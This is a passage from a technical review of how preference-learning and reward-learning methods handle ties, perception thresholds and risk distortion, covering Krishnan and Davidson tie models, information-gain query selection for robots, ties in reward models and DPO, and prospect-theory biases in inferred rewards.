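The reasoning was also much the same. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes Rao and Kupper's remark that some judges' "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect small differences. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) describes a judge who estimates the difference between two items with some error and declares a tie if the estimate is too close to zero. Krishnan added this threshold to a model that travel researchers use to calculate utility from features such as time and cost. Unlike models that give each item a separate strength, such a model can make predictions about options that nobody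 has compared yet.

Davidson took a different approach in 1970. He wanted to keep Luce's axiom, under which the odds between two options depend only on their strengths, and he made ties proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. The probabilities of a win for a, a win for b and a tie are then in the proportions

s(a) : s(b) : θ√(s(a)s(b))

where θ sets how common ties are. As Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) explain in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, equally strong items tie with probability θ/(2 + θ). If there is no tie, the odds are exactly what they would be in a model without ties.

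To compare the two models, one can choose θ = 1.72, which gives equally good options the same 46% chance of a tie as δ = 1:

| True gap | Better, worse, tie (Krishnan, Rao and Kupper) | Better, worse, tie (Davidson) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.46 | 0.27, 0.27, 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.73, 0.05, 0.22 | 0.57, 0.08, 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.95, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.80, 0.01, 0.19 |

At a gap of 2, Davidson's model predicts that 88% of the people who state a preference choose the better option. The ordinary logit model gives the same figure, whatever the value of θ. In Krishnan's model the figure is 94%, and it rises with δ because people with a high threshold state a preference only when they perceive a large difference, which is more likely to favor the better option.

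The models also differ on clear-cut comparisons. Ties become rare much more slowly in Davidson's model, which still predicts a tie 19% of the time at a gap of 4. His model could suit people who avoid committing themselves for reasons unrelated to perception. A threshold is the better explanation if ties nearly vanish when the gap is wide, which an experimenter can check by including a few easy comparisons.

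In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) likewise separate the decision to report a difference from the choice of a winner. They ask a language model, the judge, how two items such as cover letters differ. In their statistical model, the judge is more likely to mention a feature when the items differ more on it, but each feature also has its own baseline rate of mentions. Once the judge mentions a feature, the choice of winner follows the ordinary logit formula, apart from a possible preference for whichever item came first. The items may therefore differ on a feature even if the judge rarely mentions it.

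Chen and colleagues tested both tie models in direct preference optimization, a method of training language models on pairs of answers labelled better and worse. Developers often discard pairs whose answers are similar in quality. When the researchers kept such pairs and labelled one answer as the winner anyway, the trained models did worse at translation and summarization. When they labelled the pairs as ties and used either Rao and Kupper's or Davidson's formula, this decline did not occur. The two formulas produced similar results.

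These results show that a learner can use ties, but they reveal little about human perception because people did not label the ties. For translation, the researchers used an automatic quality score to pick the two most similar of 32 candidates for each sentence. They also fixed the tie parameters in advance, assuming that equally good answers tie half the time, which in Krishnan's terms is a threshold of about 1.1.

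### More options and different thresholds

With three options, the problem of the coffee cups can arise in a single decision. Lioukas (1984), in *Thresholds and Transitivity in Stochastic Consumer Choice*, extended Krishnan's model to more than two options and derived the probabilities of both transitive and intransitive indifference. Suppose three options are equally good, δ is 1, and each person perceives each option's utility once, with Gumbel noise. About 19% of people will find all three pairs about equal. Another 14% will find two of the pairs about equal but notice a difference in the third, like the coffee drinker. This model therefore predicts some intransitive indifference, which need not be a sign of confusion.

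Lioukas fitted the extended model to travellers' choices among three modes of transport between Greek cities and found evidence of thresholds. Firth and colleagues instead extend Davidson's model, adding one parameter for two-way ties and another for three-way ties while keeping the odds between outright winners unchanged. Because their model treats a tie as a set of joint winners, it can't represent someone who can't tell x from y or y from z but prefers x to z.

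A single δ may also be too simple. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) finds that one tie parameter cannot capture how often different pairs of chatbots tie, and proposes a separate parameter for each pair. It builds these from a smaller set of parameters for individual chatbots, to avoid estimating each pair's parameter independently.

The threshold also varies from person to person. *Thresholds and indifference in stated choice surveys* (Cantillo, Amaya and Ortúzar, 2010) treats it as a random quantity and estimates its distribution from survey answers. The threshold can depend on a respondent's social and economic characteristics and on the conditions of the choice. For example, someone might overlook a difference when commuting in a hurry but notice it when planning a holiday.

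The coffee drinker fails to taste a difference in one feature, whereas Krishnan's threshold applies to the difference in total utility between options. One train might be an hour faster than another but $20 more expensive, so that the two differences cancel out. Krishnan's model then predicts many "about equal" answers, although the passenger can see both differences. Conversely, several differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a total above δ. *Implications of thresholds in discrete choice modelling* (2006) treats the smallest perceptible change in a feature as a separate type of threshold, alongside reluctance to change a habit and cut-offs for accepting or rejecting an option.

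### Fitting a model without the threshold

Cantillo and colleagues wrote about surveys in which people choose between hypothetical options. Survey designers usually aim for utility balance, offering options that people are about equally likely to choose. If one option is obviously better, nearly everyone picks it and the designer learns little. But respondents are least likely to notice a difference between the options when they are balanced.

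The researchers fitted models with and without thresholds to synthetic data and to real survey answers. They found that when thresholds exist, a model that omits them can misestimate people's preferences and mispredict their choices. *Implications of thresholds in discrete choice modelling* had reached the same conclusion four years earlier, also with both kinds of data. The synthetic data provide more direct evidence because simulated respondents' true preferences are known, unlike those of real respondents, so any error in the estimates is visible. However, this evidence applies only to people who resemble the simulated respondents.

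An example shows how large the errors can be. Suppose a survey asks people to choose between two trains in each of two questions. In the first question, one train is 2 minutes faster, and in the second, one is $3 cheaper. The time saving is truly worth 1 unit of utility and the fare cut 6 units, so a minute is worth 25 cents. Every respondent has a threshold of 3 units, and those who notice no difference toss a coin. About 55% will choose the faster train and 98% the cheaper one.

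An ordinary logit model can match both percentages, but only by assigning 0.2 units to the time saving and 3.7 to the fare cut. This puts the value of a minute at about 8 cents, a third of its true value, because the model treats a change that people failed to notice as one they didn't care about. The model also predicts that 77% of people would choose a train that is 12 minutes faster, but 98% would, because a saving that large is noticeable.

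The error would be smaller if both questions involved gaps of similar size, because the threshold would shrink both estimates by a similar factor and roughly preserve their ratio. Throwing out the respondents who see no difference doesn't solve the problem, because those who remain perceived large differences. With δ = 1, the ordinary model would then overstate a gap of 2 by 37% and a gap of 4 by 24%.

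Cantillo and colleagues conclude that a survey needs to include an indifference option, so that respondents don't have to choose between alternatives they find equally attractive. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) gives people the same option when a robot asks them to compare two of its behaviours. In the train survey, 86% of respondents would choose the indifference option for the 2-minute saving, 11.9% would choose the faster train and 1.8% the slower one. With the last two figures, Krishnan's formulas give δ − G = 2 and δ + G = 4. The threshold δ is therefore 3, and the value of the time saving, G, is 1 unit, as it should be.

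## Asking people to compare robot behaviours they can barely tell apart

A robot can choose each question based on the answers so far, whereas a survey designer usually writes all the questions in advance. *Asking Easy Questions* describes a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table and must learn how fast its user wants it to move. The robot initially treats every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely to be the user's favourite. A popular method for choosing questions then leads it to ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 m/s is better. As with the car that asked about merging at 24.9 or 25.1 mph, the question splits the range in half, but the user can't tell the options apart, so the answer is close to random.

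### Why volume removal favours identical behaviours

The method behind this question is called volume removal. When the robot updates its belief about the reward weights ω by Bayes' rule, the probabilities add up to less than 1 until it rescales them, and the missing amount is the volume removed. Let P(q) be the probability of answer q averaged over the robot's current belief. The answer then leaves a share P(q) of the belief and removes 1 − P(q), so the expected volume removed by a question is

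Σ P(q)(1 − P(q)) = 1 − Σ P(q)²

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The robot asks the question for which this number is largest.

With K possible answers, the probabilities P(q) add up to 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal 1/K. No question can therefore score higher than 1 − 1/K, which is one half when there are two answers. If the robot shows the same behaviour K times, then under the noisily rational model the person picks each copy with probability 1/K, whatever their weights are. This question reaches the maximum score, so it is a global optimum.

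Yet the answer is useless. It multiplies the belief in every ω by the same 1/K, and rescaling restores exactly the belief that the robot started with. (The published proof squares the probabilities for each ω before averaging them, which doesn't match the formula that the robot optimizes, but the conclusion is the same either way.)

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier research. *Asking Easy Questions* attributes this to the difficulty of the optimization. The search usually stops at a local optimum, a question that scores better than similar ones but not best overall. Such questions can be more informative than the true optimum, so a more thorough search could make the robot's questions worse.

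### Information gain

The alternative that *Asking Easy Questions* proposes is to ask the question with the largest information gain:

information gain = H(q | Q) − average over ω of H(q | Q, ω)

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which equals 1 at even odds and 0 when one answer is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, so it measures how unsure the person is. A question scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

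Identical behaviours now get the lowest possible score. The robot and the person are both uncertain by 1 bit, and the difference is zero.

For the plates, suppose that the user's reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from their ideal speed, and that κ = 1. The two methods then rate two possible questions as follows:

| Question | Expected volume removed | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
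|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.007 |
| 2.5 or 7.5 m/s | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Volume removal can't distinguish between the two questions, while information gain is about a hundred times higher for the second. The information gain formula needs no separate term for how easy a question is, because the robot learns little from an answer the person can't give reliably.

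This only works if the robot has a realistic model of the person. With κ = 50, the robot would predict that the person almost always answers even the 4.9 or 5.1 question correctly, and it would rate both questions at about 0.99 bits. *Asking Easy Questions* acknowledges that the accuracy of the model limits the approach.

Both methods need about the same amount of computation, and both are greedy, meaning the robot picks the best next question without planning later ones. *Asking Easy Questions* claimed that a greedy sequence would come close to the most informative one. A year later, Bıyık and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the earlier one, wrote that information gain has no such guarantee. The usual proof doesn't apply because it assumes that answers never make a later question more valuable on average, which is sometimes false.

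The robot also has to decide when to stop asking questions. *Asking Easy Questions* gives each question a cost, such as the time it takes to answer, and has the robot stop when no question's information gain exceeds its cost. In simulations, this rule stopped close to the best moment. But the proof that it is optimal has a similar weakness, because it treats the sequence of questions as fixed in advance. A question whose cost exceeds its information gain may still be worth asking if the answer helps the robot choose the next one.

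### What an "about equal" answer adds

Information gain makes indistinguishable options less common, but a user who sees two such options still has to pick one. *Asking Easy Questions* therefore adds a third answer, "About Equal", and uses Krishnan's formulas for the probabilities of all three.

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses about a user equally likely. Under the first, behaviours a and b are equally good. Under the second, a is better by 3 units of utility. The user's threshold δ is 1, which makes the factor exp(2δ) − 1 equal to 6.39. The probabilities of "about equal" are then:

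- no gap: 6.39 × 0.269 × 0.269 = 0.462
- gap of 3: 6.39 × 0.881 × 0.018 = 0.101

If the user gives this answer, the robot's belief in the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.462 / (0.462 + 0.101), or about 0.82. The table compares this with the updates after a forced choice, for which the robot uses the ordinary noisily rational model:

| Answer | Belief in "no gap" with three answers | Belief in "no gap" with a forced choice |
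|---|---|---|
| a is better | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| b is better | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| About equal | 0.82 | not offered |

If the first hypothesis is true and the user sees no difference, the third answer moves the robot's belief in that hypothesis to 0.82. If the user has to choose and tosses a coin instead, the belief moves to 0.91 or 0.34, so half the time the robot favours the wrong hypothesis. More questions would eventually correct the error, but each one takes up the user's time. For people with a threshold of 1, the question yields 0.31 bits of information with the third answer and 0.18 bits without it, even if the robot accounts for the coin tosses.

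Users who don't choose at random when they are unsure can cause worse errors. Someone who always picks the first video when unsure will shift the robot's belief in the same direction each time, unless the robot shuffles the videos.

### Tests on simulated people

*Asking Easy Questions* reports experiments on four simulated tasks: an abstract system with linear dynamics, a car driving near another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch arm reaching past obstacles. For each task, the researchers drew 100 random sets of weights to serve as simulated people and set δ to 1 whenever "About Equal" was available. They measured learning by how closely the weights in the robot's belief matched the true weights in direction.

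Information gain led to faster learning than volume removal in all four tasks, whether or not the simulated people could answer "About Equal". With information gain, they also chose the behaviour that was worse for them less often, most clearly in the early questions. Offering "About Equal" consistently reduced these mistakes further.

Part of that last reduction follows from Krishnan's formulas, in which a threshold turns many would-be mistakes into "about equal" answers. The simulated people who had to choose also seem to have followed the ordinary model, which has no threshold. If so, the comparison is between people who can perceive every difference and people who can't but are allowed to say so. It doesn't show what happens when people with a threshold have to choose, as in the plate example.

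The third answer also helped volume removal, because identical behaviours no longer got the highest possible score. With δ = 1, the three answers to a question comparing identical behaviours have probabilities of 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46, and the expected volume removed is 0.64, just below the maximum of 0.67. This improvement depends on the threshold, because with δ = ln 2 (about 0.69), each answer would have a probability of one third and identical behaviours would again be an optimal question.

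A robot won't normally be given its user's threshold, δ. In another test, the researchers gave each of 100 simulated people a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 2. The robot assumed only that δ was not negative, and learned it together with the weights. It learned more slowly than a robot that was given δ, but faster than one that offered only two answers.

Another test examined whether the third answer helps only by preventing mistakes or whether "about equal" answers are also informative. The researchers compared a robot that learned from these answers with one that ignored them and moved on to another question. Using the answers improved learning in the driving, tossing and reaching tasks but made very little difference in the linear system.

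### Tests on real people

The researchers also tested their method with 15 people in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 people on a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features of the task, described in plain language, to encourage them to answer consistently. Each then answered 30 questions in random order, half chosen by volume removal and half by information gain. After every question, they rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and answered yes or no to "Can you tell the difference between the options presented?"

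Participants found the information gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several questions whose options they could not tell apart, while information gain largely avoided this. That difference was significant for driving and tossing but not for the Fetch robot. At the end of the driving and tossing studies, participants compared two behaviours, each optimized for the reward function learned by one of the methods, and significantly preferred the one based on information gain.

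But every question in these studies was a forced choice. *Asking Easy Questions* therefore provides evidence from real people for information gain, which doesn't need a threshold. Its evidence for the "About Equal" answer and Krishnan's formulas comes only from simulated people. They answered according to the same formulas that the robot used to interpret their answers, so the simulations couldn't test whether the formulas describe real people.

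The researchers could have partly tested Krishnan's model with the answers they already had to the yes-or-no question. If the model is right, participants should have answered "no" more often as the gap in estimated reward between the two options narrowed, and the rate of "no" answers would have given a rough estimate of δ. It would be rough because people can see that two options differ and still consider them equally good, as with the faster but more expensive train.

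### When close decisions are the informative ones

A later result seems to support the opposite conclusion. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied an observer who watches someone's decisions instead of asking questions. They proved that the observer can identify the person's preferences exactly only if some of those decisions are close to the point of indifference.

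Their main example is a doctor in an emergency room who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The doctor can make two kinds of mistake. Treating a healthy patient has a cost c, and failing to treat a heart attack has a cost 1 − c. If the evidence suggests a heart attack with probability q, the expected costs are:

- treat: (1 − q) × c
- don't treat: q × (1 − c)

Treating has the lower expected cost whenever q is above c. A doctor who considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment has c = 0.1, and treats every patient whose probability of a heart attack is above 10%. An observer who knows each patient's probability can infer c from the probability at which the doctor starts treating.

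The number of decisions that the observer needs depends on how many patients are near this point. To estimate c to within ε with 95% confidence, it is enough to see

ln(40) / (p_c × ε)

decisions, where p_c measures how densely the patients' probabilities are packed around c. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1, and 74 decisions are enough for a margin of 0.05. If patients near the threshold are ten times rarer, the number rises to 738. And if the evidence always settles the diagnosis, no number of decisions is enough. Every doctor treats a patient who is certainly having a heart attack, so such decisions are compatible with any c.

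Information gain also gives this last result. When all the candidate doctors would make the same decision, the robot has no uncertainty about the decision, so the gain is zero.

The disagreement over close decisions comes from different assumptions about people. Laidlaw and Russell's doctor treats at a probability of 10.1% and never treats at 9.9%. For someone who can discriminate this perfectly, the second term of the information gain formula is zero, and asking about 4.9 or 5.1 m/s is an excellent question. *Asking Easy Questions* assumes instead that people become less reliable as the options get closer. Laidlaw and Russell allow for some imperfect doctors, such as one who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, and show that c can still be recovered under certain conditions, but they assume that this doctor also applies the resulting threshold without error.

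The word "uncertain" also has different meanings in the two papers. Laidlaw and Russell's doctor is uncertain about the facts, which doesn't necessarily make the decision hard. With c = 0.1 and a 50% chance of a heart attack, the diagnosis is about as unclear as it can be, but not treating has nine times the expected loss of treating. The robot's user, by contrast, knows both speeds exactly but can't tell which is better.

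Close questions can be useful even with people who have a threshold, provided the options differ in important ways. A passenger who values a minute at 30 cents gains nothing overall by paying 30 cents to save 1 minute or $3 to save 10 minutes. A passenger who values a minute at 40 cents would gain 10 cents from the first offer but $1 from the second, so the second question is much better at telling the two apart. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s is a poor question because the gap is tiny for everyone, including someone whose ideal speed is 1 m/s.

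The "about equal" answer lets the robot locate the point of indifference even though the passenger can't perceive it directly. Suppose the threshold is worth $1 and the noise is very small. As the price of saving 10 minutes rises, the passenger accepts up to $2, answers "about equal" from $2 to $4, and refuses above $4. The middle of the "about equal" range is $3, which gives the correct value of 30 cents a minute. If the robot forces a choice and the passenger picks the slower train whenever they are unsure, they stop paying for the faster one at $2, and the robot infers that a minute is worth only 20 cents.

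A robot might therefore begin with questions that are easy for anyone to answer and move towards closer ones as it learns. It can't avoid close questions entirely, since the hypotheses left after the early questions make similar predictions and only a close decision can separate them. At that stage, the time and effort each question takes become important. If a more precise estimate wouldn't noticeably change the robot's behaviour, the user gains nothing from answering more questions.

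### Demonstrations and sliders

Even an easy comparison conveys at most 1 bit, so a robot may need many. Bıyık and colleagues reduce the number by first asking the person to demonstrate the task, for example by moving the robot's arm. The robot treats the demonstration as a noisily rational choice among all possible movements and uses it to form an initial belief about ω. It then refines this belief with comparisons chosen by information gain.

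They argue that collecting demonstrations before asking questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. The robot can use a demonstration to choose more informative questions, whereas earlier questions don't affect the demonstration. This argument is sound for a single question but less secure for several, because the greedy choice at each step doesn't always produce the best sequence.

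Demonstrations also have biases. Bıyık and colleagues cite Kwon and colleagues' finding that people regularly take or avoid risks in ways that lower their expected reward. They also cite a study suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Comparisons can correct a misleading demonstration only if the robot doesn't give the demonstration too much weight at the start.

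Letting people show how strongly they prefer one behaviour also gets more from each question. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), users do this by moving a slider between two behaviours. The slider significantly improved learning in simulations and in a user study. Users found a plain choice slightly easier and, to the researchers' surprise, considered the two kinds of answer equally expressive.

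A slider left in the middle works like an "about equal" answer, and the robot doesn't need a preset threshold for how large a difference must be to count. But someone who can't tell 4.9 from 5.1 m/s can't place a slider accurately either. The researchers model slider errors as a bell curve of fixed width and suggest a future robot could learn this width from the user.

Bıyık's doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), brings together comparisons, rankings, sliders and the active choice of questions, with applications that include driving simulations, home robots and leg exoskeletons. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still uses information gain, and combines it with a model in which each feature has its own rationality coefficient for each question. If the robot expects a person to pay attention to a cup's height but not to the arm's speed, it can assign speed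 a low coefficient so that it doesn't conclude from the answer that the person is indifferent to speed.

### Ties in reward models

Many robots and most chatbots now learn from comparisons through a reward model, a neural network that scores behaviours or answers. Instead of keeping a probability for every possible ω, developers adjust the network to make the observed comparisons as likely as possible. They usually record a comparison as 1 if one option won and 0 if the other did. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, set out a common way of including ties, which is to record them as 0.5. With p as the ordinary model's probability that the first option wins, a tie then adds this penalty to the network's training loss:

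−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p)

The penalty is smallest at p = ½, so each tie pulls the two scores together.

In the earlier example with gaps of 0 and 3, recording the tie as 0.5 has the same effect as multiplying each belief by √(p(1 − p)). This raises the belief in the first hypothesis to 0.70, compared with 0.82 under Krishnan's model with δ = 1. How much a tie should count depends on the threshold. If δ is close to zero, people rarely answer "about equal", and only when the options really are close, so a tie should raise the belief to 0.85. If δ is 3, people give that answer often, so a tie should raise the belief only to 0.65.

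*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) gives ties an adjustable weight when training a robot's reward function. A weight of 2 would exactly match Krishnan's model for a very small threshold. But no single weight is right for everyone, because some people say "about equal" much more readily than others. The weight also doesn't change how the robot interprets a win, whereas Krishnan's model treats a win as evidence that the person perceived a gap larger than δ.

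Other recent robotics research treats ties in different ways. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model judges a simulated robot arm, and labellers may have the option to report no discernible preference. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) also uses an AI model to compare videos of robots but, to keep the labels informative, instructs it to declare a tie only if both videos show the same level of task completion. In Krishnan's terms, the instruction is meant to lower the judge's δ, but it can't make the judge better at telling the videos apart. If the judge then picks winners it can't reliably identify, the labels will look more informative than they are.

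*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adds five types of noise to simulated people's answers, and counts "equal" as one of them, alongside mistakes. This is a reasonable way to test whether a method copes with messy data. But it would poorly describe users who say "equal" because they can't see a difference, since their answers carry information about the reward.

Developers of language models have often discarded ties. Chen and colleagues note that the team behind Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, dropped pairs of similar responses from one stage of training. The tie formulas that Chen and colleagues tested instead use such pairs to push the difference between the two rewards towards zero, whereas the standard method would push it wider. Including ties also kept the trained model closer to its original behaviour, which developers often want.

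*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also reports benefits from adding ties to the preference model, but its researchers had no data on ties declared by people, which they say are expensive and slow to collect. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also used an automatic judge in place of people. Developers will therefore have to let users answer "about equal" if they want to measure how often users see two robot behaviours that way and how large a difference users need before they choose one.

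## What goes wrong when a robot learns rewards from distorted choices

If people have to choose between options they can't tell apart, a robot will underestimate their weaker preferences. If a person gives probabilities too much or too little weight, the robot's estimates can be wrong in either direction, even if the person notices every difference and never makes random errors.

### The cost of a collision

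Suppose a passenger considers a minor collision as bad as 100 minutes of delay, and the value function is linear (α = 1). An autonomous car can take a fast route with a 5% chance of a collision or a slower, safe route. A passenger who weighed the risk correctly would accept up to 5 minutes of delay to avoid it, because 0.05 × 100 = 5. With the 1992 exponent for losses, γ⁻ = 0.69, a 5% chance has a weight of 0.1114, so the passenger accepts up to 11.14 minutes.

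The car can find this limit by offering safe routes of different lengths. If it assumes that the passenger weighs probabilities correctly, it solves

0.05 × collision cost = 11.14

and concludes that a collision is as bad as 223 minutes of delay, 2.2 times the true cost.

Nobody would notice the error if every risky route had a 5% chance of a collision. The car's collision penalty is too high and its probability weight too low by the same factor, so it predicts the passenger's choices perfectly. Its predictions become wrong when the risk changes. At a 50% chance, the car predicts that the passenger would accept a delay of up to 0.5 × 223 = 111 minutes to avoid the risk. The passenger gives that chance a weight of 0.454 and would accept only 45 minutes, so the car overstates their aversion to the risk by a factor of about 2.5. At a 1% chance, the car understates the aversion, predicting a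 limit of 2.2 minutes when the passenger would accept 4.0.

The cost that the car infers also depends on the risk it asks about:

| Chance of a collision | Longest delay the passenger accepts (minutes) | Collision cost the car infers (true cost: 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 | 397 |
| 5% | 11.1 | 223 |
| 25% | 29.4 | 117 |
| 50% | 45.4 | 91 |
| 95% | 85.0 | 89 |

Loss aversion cancels out here because the delay and the collision are both losses. But if the passenger takes the later arrival time as the reference point, saving time counts as a gain. With the 1992 values of λ and γ, they would then take the fast route only if it saved at least 24 minutes, and the car would infer that they consider a collision as bad as a 480-minute delay. The same passenger can therefore appear to mind collisions about twice or nearly five times as much as they do, depending on their reference point.

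### Simulated users who misweigh risk

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* tests in simulation whether a robot does better when it accounts for prospect theory. The robot moves among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. It can take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. Because an action's outcome depends on what the pedestrians do, the researchers simulated each action 50 times in each scene. For every run they recorded the smallest distance to a pedestrian, how far the robot made pedestrians deviate, its progress towards the goal, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions.

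Simulated users, called teachers, compared pairs of actions, and two learners estimated the weights of the five features from the answers. One teacher used expected utility. The other two used cumulative prospect theory, one with the 1992 parameters and one with stronger distortions (λ = 3 and both weighting exponents at 0.5). One learner assumed that the teachers used expected utility, and the other estimated the prospect theory parameters along with the feature weights.

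The researchers then compared the actions that the learners chose in new scenes with the teacher's own choices. They measured regret, the value lost by following the learner instead of the teacher:

| Teacher | Expected-utility learner | Prospect-theory learner |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Lower regret | Higher regret |
| Prospect theory, 1992 parameters | Regret stays higher | Regret falls steadily with more answers |
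| Prospect theory, stronger distortions | Regret stays higher | Regret falls steadily with more answers |

The simpler learner does better in the first row because it has less to learn. Prospect theory reduces to expected utility when λ and all the exponents equal 1, so the more flexible learner could also have described the first teacher. But it had to estimate those values from the answers, which takes more data, so a robot that corrects for distortions its user doesn't have will learn more slowly.

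All the teachers were synthetic, and the researchers leave tests with people for future work. As one would expect, each learner did best with a teacher that matched the learner's assumptions. The results show that a mismatch between learner and teacher can matter in a task with realistic features, but they don't show how often real users resemble the second or third teacher.

Regret also measures the robot's actions rather than its estimate of the reward. Even with all five weights correct, the expected-utility learner would have chosen differently from a teacher who overweights rare collisions. The collision example makes it plausible that this learner also distorts the reward function, as the researchers suggest, but comparing the learned weights with the true ones would be better evidence.

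Another problem is that the "1992" teacher uses Prelec's weighting curve with exponents that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for a different formula. With an exponent of 0.69, Prelec's curve gives a 5% chance of a loss a weight of 0.119, compared with 0.111 under their formula, and a 2% chance a weight of 0.077, compared with 0.062. These differences are probably too small to change which learner wins. They would grow at lower probabilities, but with 50 runs per action, the rarest possible event has a probability of 2%, which is presumably far higher than the rate at which real robots hit people.

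### When a bias reveals more about the reward

A biased person can be as easy to learn from as a rational one, provided the robot knows the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who plan several steps ahead. A rational planner rates each action by its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to, averaged over the possible results. The researchers altered one part of this calculation at a time to produce eight departures from rationality, including random noise, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control.

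They tested these simulated people in 20 random worlds, each with ten states and 64 possible reward functions. The learner knew exactly how each person was biased and updated its belief by Bayes' rule. For seven of the eight departures from rationality, there was at least one setting where 30 steps of behaviour let the learner infer the true reward function better than rational behaviour did.

For example, a person might choose between an action with an unknown positive reward and one with a reward of zero. A rational person always takes the first, whether its reward is 1 or 3, so an observer can't learn the reward's size from their choices. A noisily rational person with κ = 1 takes it 73% of the time if the reward is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3. An observer who knows κ can therefore work out the reward from enough choices. The observer needs to know κ because a reward of 1 with κ =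 3 also gives 95%.

In a simulated driving task, the learner inferred more about a driver's rewards when the driver was short-sighted. The driver merged between two other cars, and the learner had to tell which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the learner found out almost nothing about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. With these short-sighted drivers, the typical probability that the learner gave to the true weight rose from 25% to about 50%.

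The researchers' version of prospect theory was the only bias that never helped in the random worlds. It values each gain r at log(1 + r) and multiplies losses by a constant, but leaves out probability weighting. A person with this bias behaves exactly like a rational person whose rewards are closer together, so it isn't surprising that their choices reveal no more than a rational person's.

People who follow prospect theory with probability weighting can sometimes reveal more through their choices than people who maximize expected reward. Suppose a shortcut leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, while a longer path has a sure reward of 4. The person may value the rooms at 10 and 0, or at 5 each. Someone who maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut either way. Under prospect theory with the 1992 parameters for gains, the longer path has a value of 3.4, while the shortcut has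 a value of 3.2 if the rooms are worth 10 and 0, and 4.1 if they are worth 5 each. The person therefore takes the longer path in the first case and the shortcut in the second. Their choice reveals how they value the rooms, which is useful if a robot can later steer towards the better one.

These benefits disappear if the robot has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as noisily rational, it often gave the true reward function a lower probability than before it saw any behaviour. But a learner that assumed the right type of bias at the wrong strength usually did much better than one that assumed only noise.

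In the collision example, an approximate correction helps when the passenger distorts probabilities roughly as the car assumes, but it can make the estimate worse when they don't. If the car assumes γ⁻ = 0.61 for a passenger whose exponent is really 0.69, it infers a cost of 85 minutes, much closer to the true 100 than the 223 it infers with no correction. But if the passenger weighs probabilities correctly, a car that assumes γ⁻ = 0.69 infers a cost of only 45 minutes. If the passenger has learned the risk by riding in the car and treats 5% as if it were 2%, they will accept a delay of 2 minutes, from which the uncorrected car infers a cost of 40 minutes and the corrected car infers 18. A robot should therefore find out how its user learned about a risk before it corrects for prospect theory.

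### How much a small error in the model matters

No model of human choice is perfect, so designers need to know whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result on this question.

The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any recorded behaviour, one can construct a hypothetical person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's, but whose reward function is very different from the one the robot infers. This person is much more likely than the model predicts to choose exactly the recorded angles, but only if they have an unexpected reward function. These spikes in probability can be extremely narrow, so the model is almost right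 overall, but all the robot's data come from inside them, where the model is badly wrong.

Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice, since nobody has biases tailored to the angles that a robot happens to record. Their encouraging result rules out these cases by assuming that the logarithm of each choice probability is strongly concave in the reward weights, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. They then prove that

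average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the KL divergence is the measure of prediction error that Kwon and colleagues used. If a better model halves the divergence, it also halves the upper limit on the squared error.

The limit can still be loose, because c depends on how informative the choices are. When the risk of a collision is 5%, raising its penalty by 1 minute changes the expected loss by only 0.05 minutes, compared with 0.5 minutes when the risk is 50%. For equally balanced choices, this makes c about 100 times smaller at 5% than at 50%. The limit is therefore loosest for rare risks, where people's weights are also most distorted relative to the true probabilities.

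Hong and colleagues also ran experiments that did not use prospect theory. In simulated mazes and a game of landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the learned reward. They then recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a network to imitate them. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The robot's estimate of where the players wanted to land kept improving as the researchers gradually shifted its model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards the trained network.

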